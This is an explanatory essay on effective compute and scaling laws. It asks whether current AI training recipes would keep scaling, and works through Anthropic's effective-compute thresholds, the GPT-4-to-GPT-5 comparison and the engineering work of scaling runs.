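# Whether today's AI training methods can scale to very high capabilities, and why effective-compute forecasts depend on it

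## How AI models are trained and what effective compute measures

Effective compute measures the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model as the amount of computation that one fixed training method, usually an older one, would need to produce an equally capable model. Forecasters use it because AI improves both when companies use more computation for each new generation of models and when researchers find ways to get more out of the same computation. Effective compute puts both kinds of progress on one scale, so a forecaster can draw a single line through past models and extend it to future ones. Far beyond today's models, though, the meaning of that line depends on how well the older method would work at a scale nobody has tried.

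### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the values of these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

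The cost of all this is arithmetic. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the physical compute of a training run is the number of FLOP that the run uses. For a network with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a common approximation is

C = 6ND.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass, in which the algorithm calculates the adjustments, takes roughly four.

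*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates the extra training behind Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters that can call on tools such as a calculator. The extra training ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262 million tokens. Using the formula, we multiply this total by 6 billion parameters and by 6 to get about 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training the underlying model had taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. Because these figures vary so widely, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

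Pre-training produces a network that continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers add further stages, known together as post-training. One is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions and then training it to score well with a second model that predicted human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.3% as much compute as pre-training.

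Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a newer kind of post-training. The developer collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, so nobody has to write out example solutions. The model generates many attempts at each task, the program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It also makes training compute harder to calculate, because generating the attempts takes computation as well as learning from them, and C = 6ND covers only the learning.

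"Training recipe" here means the whole procedure that turns computation and data into a model: network architecture, objectives, data preparation, optimisation and post-training.

### Why scaling laws invite extrapolation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how performance changes as a developer scales up one recipe. Researchers train a series of models from small to large, change nothing else, and record the loss of each. The results tend to fit a curve of the form

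L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−α).

L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however much compute goes in, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and α belong to the recipe. Subtracting L₀ and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L₀) = log a − α·log C,

which is a straight line. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, followed this procedure: they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to their best runs from 10^16 FLOP upward.

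On such a line, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, each OOM removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, whether compute grows from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. The formula includes no point at which this pattern stops. Developers also have a commercial reason to extend the line, because they can fit it to cheap runs and estimate the likely result of a run that costs many millions of dollars before paying for it.

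The best-known correction in the field shows how extrapolating scaling trends can go wrong. Under C = 6ND, a developer can use a given amount of compute to train a bigger network on less text or a smaller one on more. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from scaling experiments that most of any additional compute should go into a bigger network. Two years later a DeepMind team, whose model was named Chinchilla, found that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and to parameters left out of the count. Kaplan's trend lines fitted the experimental data well but were a poor guide a few OOMs beyond it.

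Loss is also only a stand-in for what people care about, which is whether a model can do a task. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, usually run from 0 to 100%, so they cannot keep rising in a straight line. In a newsletter post on software progress, the research organisation Epoch AI draws its diagrams with an abstract "capabilities" axis. It suggests measuring capabilities with either a combined index of many benchmarks or the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete. Forecasting that capability on such a scale will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute requires a further assumption beyond the scaling law for loss.

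### From two curves to one multiplier

Take an older recipe A and a newer recipe B, and plot the capability each one reaches against the logarithm of physical compute. If B is better, its curve lies to the left of A's, because B reaches any given capability with less compute. If the two curves are parallel, the horizontal gap between them is the same at every height, and one number S describes the whole improvement. Effective compute is then

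E = S × C,

where C is physical compute and S is the software multiplier. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, draws the same line between "physical FLOP", which money and hardware determine, and "effective FLOP", which also takes in better algorithms.

The formula follows from a more general definition. Write P_A(C) for the performance that recipe A reaches with compute C, and P_B(C) for the same thing with recipe B. The effective compute of a model that a developer trained with B is the amount E that solves

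P_A(E) = P_B(C).

Now let both curves be straight lines with the same slope m, and let B's line sit s units to the left:

P_A(C) = k + m·log₁₀C

P_B(C) = k + m·(log₁₀C + s).

Setting P_A(E) equal to P_B(C) gives log₁₀E = log₁₀C + s, so E = 10^s × C, and the multiplier S is 10^s. The constants k and m drop out, and stretching or squeezing the vertical axis would also leave E unchanged. This is much of the unit's appeal. We can't say whether five percentage points on a maths test are worth more than five on a reading test, but we can compare how much extra compute each gain would have required.

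The gap between the same two curves can also be measured vertically, as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. In the notation above, this gap is m·s. Effective compute uses the horizontal gap, which is the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways.

To measure the gap in practice, Davidson and colleagues define an improvement's compute-equivalent gain by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one without the improvement and one with it. If C′ is the compute that the unimproved recipe would need to match the improved model's performance, the gain is C′/C. All the training should be compute-optimal, since otherwise part of the apparent gain comes from correcting a poor balance between parameters and training text.

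The third step is the hard one because it requires a larger model of the old kind. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for instance, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests is therefore more than 20-fold, but we can't tell from that comparison how much more.

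Suppose a model trained with recipe A scores 40 on a capability scale at 10^24 FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Recipe B matches A with a tenth of the compute.

| Physical compute (FLOP) | Score with recipe A | Score with recipe B | Effective compute of the B model, in units of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 50 | 10^25 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 | 10^26 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 70 | 10^27 |
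| 10^27 | 70 | 80 | 10^28 |

A developer who uses 10^27 FLOP with training recipe B gets a model that scores 80. Recipe A would need 10^28 FLOP to reach that score, so the run's effective compute is 10^28 FLOP, measured relative to recipe A. Switching to a recipe that needs a tenth of the compute for the same score therefore raises effective compute as much as training with ten times the FLOP.

### When gains multiply

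Suppose a better way of filtering the training text turns B into a recipe B2, which needs only a third of B's compute to reach the same performance. The multiplier relative to A becomes 10 × 3 = 30, so 10^27 FLOP spent on B2 counts as 3 × 10^28. The gains multiply because each is measured against the previous recipe. At one level of performance on one metric, the ratio of A's compute to B2's equals the ratio of A's to B's times the ratio of B's to B2's. This is an arithmetic identity, so it doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks.

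Measuring two improvements separately against the same baseline and multiplying the results can overstate their combined effect. Both changes may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little once the first is in place. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models. They varied one component of a network at a time, recorded the compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss, and then combined the changes. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. That is 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of the predicted 1.3. A forecaster who estimates a long history of progress by multiplying separately measured gains could repeat this error many times.

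The gains must also be in the same ability. A tenfold gain in maths followed by a tenfold gain in following instructions is not a hundredfold gain in any ability.

Multiplying software gains by hardware gains is routine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years of such progress within one year would make an 81-fold scaleup. This calculation is correct if the threefold software gain still holds at the larger scale, as it does when the scaling curves are parallel.

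Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is hard to account for in effective compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That would suggest a multiplier of more than thirty, but the saving depends on a larger model that has already been trained, and the usual counts leave out the compute used to train it. A developer whose biggest model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make a copy that takes less compute, but cannot expect another 10^25 FLOP of distillation to match a model trained with thirty times as much compute, although E = S × C implies that it would.

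### The reference recipe and the metric

An effective-compute figure depends partly on which recipe is used as the reference. The run in the example, with 10^27 FLOP spent on B, counts as 10^28 in units of A and 10^27 in units of B. Measured against an older recipe that needs 50 times as much compute as A, it counts as 5 × 10^29. If all the curves are parallel, the choice matters little, because changing the reference is like changing from inches to centimetres and leaves every growth rate the same. If the curves are not parallel, the choice also affects the growth rates. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential against one baseline and non-existent against another.

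Published estimates also vary widely with the choice of metric, even when the model and baseline stay the same. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on maths.

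The same split appears in estimates of yearly progress. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 a year on text prediction and on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, and apparently by more than 10 a year on maths and coding. Over three years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 27, and a factor of 10 to 1,000. So two forecasters could agree on all the models and scores and still differ by about one and a half OOMs on effective compute if they used different tests to measure it.

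Although rescaling one test is harmless, as the algebra above showed, switching between tests causes problems when models improve on them at different speeds. Such differences are common because developers aim post-training at particular skills.

### Anthropic's "4x effective compute threshold"

In a September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools (Anthropic, 2023). It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. The company planned to track this by following how capabilities scaled, for example by measuring cross-entropy loss on a test set. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer.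 Because that buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that is below the warning level at one test should not become dangerous before the next.

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model did not reach the "4x effective compute threshold" relative to Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, but solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of software engineering, where Opus had solved 38%. Anthropic ran safety tests even though the model had not reached the compute threshold, and concluded that it stayed within the company's safety thresholds.

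Some readers found the two statements hard to reconcile. They thought that if a model can solve 1.7 times as many realistic programming problems as its predecessor and still count as less than a fourfold step in effective compute, then fourfold may be too large a step. Others thought the problem was the unit itself, and based their argument on models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. Developers often do this because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. One objector described three models. The first has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens. The second has a third of the parameters, trains on 180N tokens and performs about as well as the first. The third has 3N parameters and trains on 60N tokens.

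| Model | Physical compute (6ND) | Effective compute if one multiplies physical compute by the recipe's multiplier | Effective compute if one matches performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N parameters, 20N tokens | 120N² | 120N² | 120N² |
| N/3 parameters, 180N tokens | 360N² | 360N² | 120N² |
| 3N parameters, 60N tokens | 1,080N² | 1,080N² | 1,080N² |

All three models use the same architecture and methods, so the multiplier is 1 throughout. In the third column, effective compute triples twice, so a company that compares each model only with the one before it would never reach the fourfold trigger. In the last column, it stays flat and then rises ninefold. Both columns can reasonably be called effective compute. The third column uses E = S × C as a rule of thumb, applying a multiplier from well-balanced runs to every run. The last column is calculated from P_A(E) = P_B(C), by finding how much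 compute the reference recipe would have needed to match each model's performance.

Anthropic's 2023 wording fits the performance-matching method better, but the addendum gives no calculation, so outsiders cannot check which method the company used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of metric may matter even more. Anthropic attributed the model's gains in risk-related areas to incremental improvements in training and in drawing out the model's abilities. Such improvements can raise a programming score a lot while reducing the loss on a test set only a little, so the measured step could easily be modest for text prediction and large for programming.

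Anthropic later changed its definition in ways that bear on both complaints. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ties effective compute to performance on tasks relevant to the dangers in question, such as coding and science. It compares a new model with the last one that went through a full assessment, so two successive threefold increases are counted together. The policy also calls the measurement of effective compute an open research question. Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, so six months of accumulated improvements would trigger a full assessment regardless of effective compute. Effective compute defined this way covers only pre-trained models and leaves out the stage of training that uses reinforcement learning.

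### A reference that nobody has run

Anthropic's difficulty arose over a factor of four between two existing models. Forecasts use effective compute across much larger gaps, and in the opposite direction from most measurements.

Researchers usually measure software progress by looking back at an old model and finding how little compute a new training recipe needs to match its performance. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Both AlexNet and the later network that matched it with less compute were actually trained.

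Forecasting effective compute can require estimating how an old recipe would perform at scales where no one has used it. In the last row of the first table, recipe B scores 80 with 10^27 FLOP, and the run counts as 10^28 FLOP of effective compute because A would need that much to score 80. If no developer ever used A above 10^26 FLOP, where it scored 60, the rest of A's column is extrapolated. Epoch AI notes that records of existing models do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time. Only an experiment could show this, and developers have little reason to spend a record sum on an outdated recipe.

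If A's curve keeps its slope, the figure of 10^28 is correct, though untested. If the slope decreases, the true figure is larger. If A levels off at a score of 75, the equation P_A(E) = P_B(C) has no solution, because no amount of compute would let A match B's score. The shortcut E = S × C gives 10^28 in all three cases. It is therefore unclear what a forecast of 10^30 or 10^35 FLOP of effective compute describes, since nobody has run the reference recipe at anything like that scale.

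## What the scaling assumption says, and what counts as a major new method

A forecast of 10^35 FLOP of effective compute describes something definite only if the reference recipe, with minor adaptation, would reach the forecast level of capability at a finite and roughly predictable amount of compute. This is the scaling assumption. It combines three claims, and any of them can fail on its own:

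- Some finite amount of compute would take the reference recipe to the target capability.
- As compute grows, performance continues along the curve that researchers fitted to smaller runs.
- The recipe needs only minor adaptation along the way.

### How each claim can fail

Forecasters have long assumed that some finite amount of training compute would be enough. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the question as how much compute would be required with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. In the hypotheses given the most weight, Cotra scaled up the largest neural networks of the time to somewhat more than the estimated computing power of the human brain. The scaled-up network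 had about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the median training requirement was between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

That range comes from uncertainty about how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback on what it did. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible. Training compute is proportional to this length, so going from a second to a year adds about 7.5 orders of magnitude. So even if a forecaster is right that a finite amount of compute is enough, they may have little idea how much.

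A recipe can also follow its scaling curve exactly and never reach the target capability. As compute grows, the loss levels off towards the irreducible loss. If the target capability depends on something a model does not learn by getting better at predicting text, more compute only brings the recipe closer to a limit below the target.

Alternatively, the target may be within reach, but the curve may become less steep on the way. In the earlier example, recipe A would need 10^28 FLOP to score 80, but 10^30 if its slope halved beyond 10^26. One critic of the biological-anchors approach expected a change of this kind, arguing that current algorithms might soon hit diminishing returns and that researchers would then switch to others whose compute requirements grow with model size in a completely different way.

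Adaptation has to stay minor because otherwise the unit of effective compute changes. If engineers had to replace the architecture, the training objective and the source of data to get from today's scale to the target, their success would show that AI can reach the target, but not how much compute the reference recipe needs.

Some large changes of scale fall close to the line between scaling and a major new method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind it, finds it quite plausible that massively scaled-up versions of current systems could automate almost all AI research and development. He means systems trained on a range of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) that is orders of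 magnitude more diverse, with many of the tasks also orders of magnitude longer. This would require building the environments but not inventing a new method. The AI Futures Model does not represent that work separately and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland lengthened his own forecast partly because data might become a bottleneck.

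### Putting a price on new algorithms

The scaling assumption is compatible with any number of new algorithms. It requires only that each one has a price in old-recipe compute.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to show how an AI company would probably measure its algorithmic improvements in terms of compute. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms to estimate how much compute they would need to match the 2026 model's performance. If they would need 10^26 FLOP, the new algorithms are equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or a little over three.

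The company never trains the 10^26 FLOP model, so even this routine calculation relies on the scaling assumption, though only across one OOM.

If the company repeats the calculation every year, it can multiply the yearly gains into a running total. Only the first comparison uses the 2025 recipe, and each later one uses the previous year's recipe at a higher level of performance. The total can therefore keep rising even if the 2025 recipe would have levelled off by 2028. The company can calculate this total without assuming much about how old recipes perform at enormous scales. However, the total equals the compute that the 2025 recipe would need only if each year's gain is the same at every level of performance.

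Measured software progress also depends on the unit used. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* shows that the same accounting works with GPU-hours, the time that the chips spend on a run, instead of FLOP. Better code that keeps the chips busier saves GPU-hours but leaves the number of operations unchanged. Much of the engineering behind a larger run is of this kind, so it doesn't count as software progress when the unit is FLOP.

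The assumption also doesn't imply that scaling up existing methods is the most efficient route, or that anyone will take it. Epoch AI treats the compute requirement in its Direct Approach model as a soft upper bound, because researchers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training large models to emulate it. It considers the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models, which produce output one token at a time, remain the dominant approach, but a major new method could displace them.

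### Testing for a major new method

Forecasters have often distinguished steady gains in efficiency from breakthroughs that make an impossible or astronomically expensive training run feasible. We can classify a particular method by how its compute-equivalent gain over the old recipe, G(C), changes with C, the compute spent on the new method. If G stays constant, the method is an ordinary improvement, which the old recipe can match with a fixed multiple of the compute. If no realistic amount of compute would let the old recipe match it, the method is a major new one.

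Many methods fall between these, with a G that is finite but grows with C. Strictly speaking, all of them change how capability grows with compute, but a slight change of slope hardly amounts to a new paradigm, so we need a threshold. For forecasting, a suitable threshold is to count a method as a new paradigm if the gain measured today would be off by more than an order of magnitude at the forecast's scale.

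**From the LSTM to the Transformer.** An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, lets each position in the text draw directly on all earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute-efficiency gain from switching to the Transformer grows with scale, from about 8-fold at the weaker performance they tested to an estimated 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The figure from small experiments was therefore too low by about an order of magnitude at 2017 scale, so the Transformer counts as a major new method.

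It is harder to say whether a large enough LSTM would eventually have caught up. On the fitted curves, an LSTM with enough compute reaches any loss that a Transformer reaches, but only because Gundlach and colleagues used the same irreducible loss for both. FLOP counts also leave out training time. An LSTM has to process its text in order, so developers cannot spread its training across many chips as easily as a Transformer's, and a giant LSTM might take far too long to train even if the compute were available.

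**From dense to mixture-of-experts models.** A dense network uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts network sends each token through only a few of its parts. Davidson illustrates scale dependence with a made-up case in which this design is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. At 10^25 FLOP, a developer could therefore match a mixture-of-experts model by training a dense one with four times the compute. If the made-up trend continued, the gain would be about 15-fold at 10^30 FLOP and 53-fold at 10^35. A forecaster who kept using a factor of 4 would be off by less than a factor of 10 at 10^30 and slightly more than that at 10^35. By this test, mixture-of-experts is an ordinary improvement for most forecasts and a borderline case for the most distant ones.

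Mixture-of-experts may also be unusual in continuing to help so much at larger scales. One forum critic of effective compute said that it does scale, although it uses data less efficiently. The critic argued that most other improvements help only with particular abilities or depend on data that runs out, and that perhaps 1.5-fold annual progress would hold up when extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. If so, we can infer little about how much compute most methods would save at 10^35 FLOP from how much they save at today's scale.

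Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model. After a small amount of extra training, o1 did much better than GPT-4o on hard science questions and competition maths. Epoch AI estimates that using the same extra compute to continue GPT-4o's pre-training would have produced negligible gains.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning was the better use of that compute, but it doesn't settle whether more pre-training could have matched o1. The comparison shows only that pre-training with the compute OpenAI used for the reasoning stage would not have been enough. It might have taken a hundred times as much, or no amount might have been enough.

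Reinforcement learning may have made the curve of capability against effective compute steeper. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 scored about one human standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams, with 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The reasoning model o3 scored about one standard deviation above o1 in competitive programming and on a maths contest, and OpenAI said it had used ten times the compute. If total training compute rose tenfold, the slopes look similar, which suggests an ordinary improvement. If the tenfold increase applied only to a reinforcement-learning stage that was still a small part of training, total compute rose by much less, and the curve for reasoning models is far steeper than the old one.

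Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so the model retains what it learns on the job only while that information is in the text it is processing. A new method might let a model learn from a year of work at a company as an employee does. More pre-training could not supply the same knowledge, because that year had not happened when training ended. On a narrow reading, then, today's methods could never match the new one.

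Kokotajlo suggests in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that combining existing techniques might make up the difference. Models could manage huge systems of files, and developers could update the parameters regularly and quickly build new environments to train on. If that works, developers can achieve continual learning with finite resources, but much of what they need is labour and compute used after release, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Whether advanced AI needs continual learning at all is a separate dispute.

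### GPT-4's recipe at 10,000 times the compute

One of the AI Futures Model's developers illustrated the unit with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. In the model, the step between them is about a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4 OOMs. At the rate Redwood Research uses for recent progress, about 15-fold a year, the increase over those 29 months would be roughly 700-fold, which is more than an OOM smaller.

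Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 2 × 10^29, which is about the largest run likely to be feasible by 2030 according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, with electrical power as the first constraint. The claim therefore implies that OpenAI achieved results in 2025 that its old training methods could not have matched until about 2030.

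With C = 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would train a network of about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Both numbers are a hundred times what the same rule gives for GPT-4's compute.

The figure of 10,000 is right only if that much text exists and the network keeps learning something new from it. Participants in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of compute and data limits, doubted that raw token counts are a good measure of how much a network can learn from text. One pointed out that descriptions of 10,000 different churches look diverse, but for a model learning to work out what a building is for, they are the same exercise 10,000 times. Another replied that scaling laws already account for this by showing small gains from exponentially more data, and that repeating the same text reduces the returns further.

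Data quality also matters. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and much of the rest of the measured gain from a handful of algorithms that work better at larger scales. One forum commenter argued that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's dataset would be substantially worse on every benchmark, even if that dataset were enlarged to the size of GPT-4's. If the same is true one generation later, 820 trillion tokens like those GPT-4 was trained on might not make up for the better data used to train GPT-5.

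The enlarged GPT-4 would also have to complete long tasks. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In the developer's reading of METR's results, GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes, however much text it generates while working, whereas GPT-5 can complete tasks of more than two hours. Running the older model for longer does not close this gap, so larger-scale training would have to close it. A network trained to predict text and then to please human raters would have to learn to plan, check and correct work that takes a skilled programmer two hours, without the large-scale practice on checkable tasks that reasoning models get. That may be possible, since predicting text about long projects requires some understanding of how they go. But nobody has shown it, and if it is impossible, GPT-5 is not equivalent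 to GPT-4 with 10,000 times the compute, because no amount of compute would make GPT-4's recipe match it.

### Whether a paradigm shift makes effective compute infinite

In a forum discussion, Tom Davidson raised the possibility of a paradigm shift that would bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this seemed impossible by definition, since any rise in capabilities counts as a rise in effective compute. The reader suggested that Davidson might have meant that no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up, which would make the effective-compute figure infinite.

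Davidson replied that he was thinking of a change of units. If each doubling of compute in a new paradigm raised capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today, the shift might bring more than ten years of progress at the 2020–2025 rate. That progress might amount to more than 10 OOMs of effective compute in the old paradigm's units, but only a couple of OOMs in the new one's.

A doubling of compute is about 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and a 1,000-fold increase is 3 OOMs, so if the new recipe gains as much from a doubling as the old one gains from a 1,000-fold increase, its curve is ten times as steep. Suppose the old recipe gains 10 points per OOM, the new one gains 100, and both score 60 at 10^26 FLOP.

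| Physical compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Score | Compute the old recipe would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 60 | 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 90 | 10^29 |
| 10^27 | 160 | 10^36 |

A developer who goes from the first row to the last has only made the training run ten times as large. In new units, effective compute rises by one OOM, all of it from physical compute. In old units, it rises by ten OOMs, of which one comes from physical compute and nine count as software progress, even though the developer uses the same algorithm in every row.

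Davidson's answer works as long as the old curve keeps rising. If the old recipe levels off at 75, the last two rows have no entry in the right-hand column, and the reader's suggestion of infinity is more accurate. A forecaster could still use the new units, but only once the new method exists and someone has measured its curve.

The AI Futures Model formally defines effective compute relative to the present-day training process. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still set a level of effective compute for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. It estimated that level from trends in task length, programmers' productivity and revenue, without running or simulating an old training recipe at larger scales. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one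 of the developers wrote that the team would like to interpret effective compute as abstract "capability", or as something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On that interpretation, a paradigm shift cannot make effective compute infinite, but 10^35 FLOP becomes a position on a capability scale rather than an amount of computation that would produce the forecast system with a known recipe.

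## The labour needed to adapt a recipe to a larger scale

The scaling assumption allows for minor adaptation, and every larger training run needs some. Adaptation labour is the engineering and data work that makes an existing recipe run well at a larger scale, without inventing a new method. Effective compute leaves this labour out because a count of FLOP doesn't include it.

In August 2026, a researcher with experience of training large models described smooth scaling as a regime that developers have to reach and then stay in. It depends on five conditions:

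- a training objective that keeps rewarding better predictions
- data with ever more structure to learn
- an architecture that stays numerically stable
- an optimisation algorithm that keeps reducing the loss
- the computer systems to run it all

Each condition gets harder to meet as scale grows. Researchers have largely worked out the first four, so the systems are now often the biggest challenge. This account is based more on experience than measurement, but developers of open models have published a good deal about what went wrong in their runs.

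### Settings that change with size

Under C = 6ND with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, ten times the compute trains a network with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as much text. Engineers first have to reset the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that in a standard set-up, the size of these steps relative to the parameters shifts as layers get wider, so the best learning rate changes with scale. Searching for it at full size would mean repeating the largest run many times.

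Engineers therefore search on small models and extrapolate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six open models, reports that the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of parameters active on each token. By that rule, a run with ten times the compute needs a learning rate about 1.8 times lower. The K2 Team also had to choose a batch size, the amount of text the network processes between adjustments. It first aimed for 67 million tokens, close to what another developer had used, then tested scaled-down versions of that batch on three small networks. Halving the batch lowered the training loss on all three. The gains on held-out text were small, and on one network the loss rose slightly, but the team still halved the batch for its largest model.

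Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) removes some of this work. It adjusts the network's starting values and learning rates according to the width of each layer, so that the best settings stay about the same as the network grows. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the method's inventors carried settings from a network of 40 million parameters to one of 6.7 billion, and the search used about 7% as much compute as one pre-training run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) summarises later research which found that the benefit appears mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust another setting. According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), nobody understands well why settings found on small networks work so well on large ones, which is a reason for caution about relying on the method across several more orders of magnitude.

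Scaling can be very regular when the settings are right. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same text, and when the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the loss curves nearly coincided. Forecasters hope for this kind of regularity, but the four runs span slightly less than one order of magnitude of compute.

### Keeping a run stable

Near step 199,555 of the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team reloaded a copy of the model saved shortly before the jump and tried again. Six attempts reached the same point, and five failed there. Going back several thousand steps got the run past that point, but it soon got stuck again. The software restarted it from one saved copy more than forty times before going back to an earlier copy worked. The team had deliberately set no limit on such restarts, because repeated failures at one step are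 a sign that an engineer needs to intervene.

The table gives the number of rollbacks in each of the six runs, with compute calculated from C = 6ND using active parameters.

| K2-Horizon model (total parameters) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1 |
| 36 billion, mixture-of-experts | 6.1 × 10^23 | 5 |
| 7 billion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 43 |
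| 375 billion, mixture-of-experts | 2.1 × 10^24 | 40 |
| 32 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 13 |

Training instability shows no clear trend with compute. The run that used the most FLOP was fairly stable, while a much smaller one needed the most rollbacks. Forecasters therefore can't use figures like these to predict how much trouble a 10^28 FLOP run would cause.

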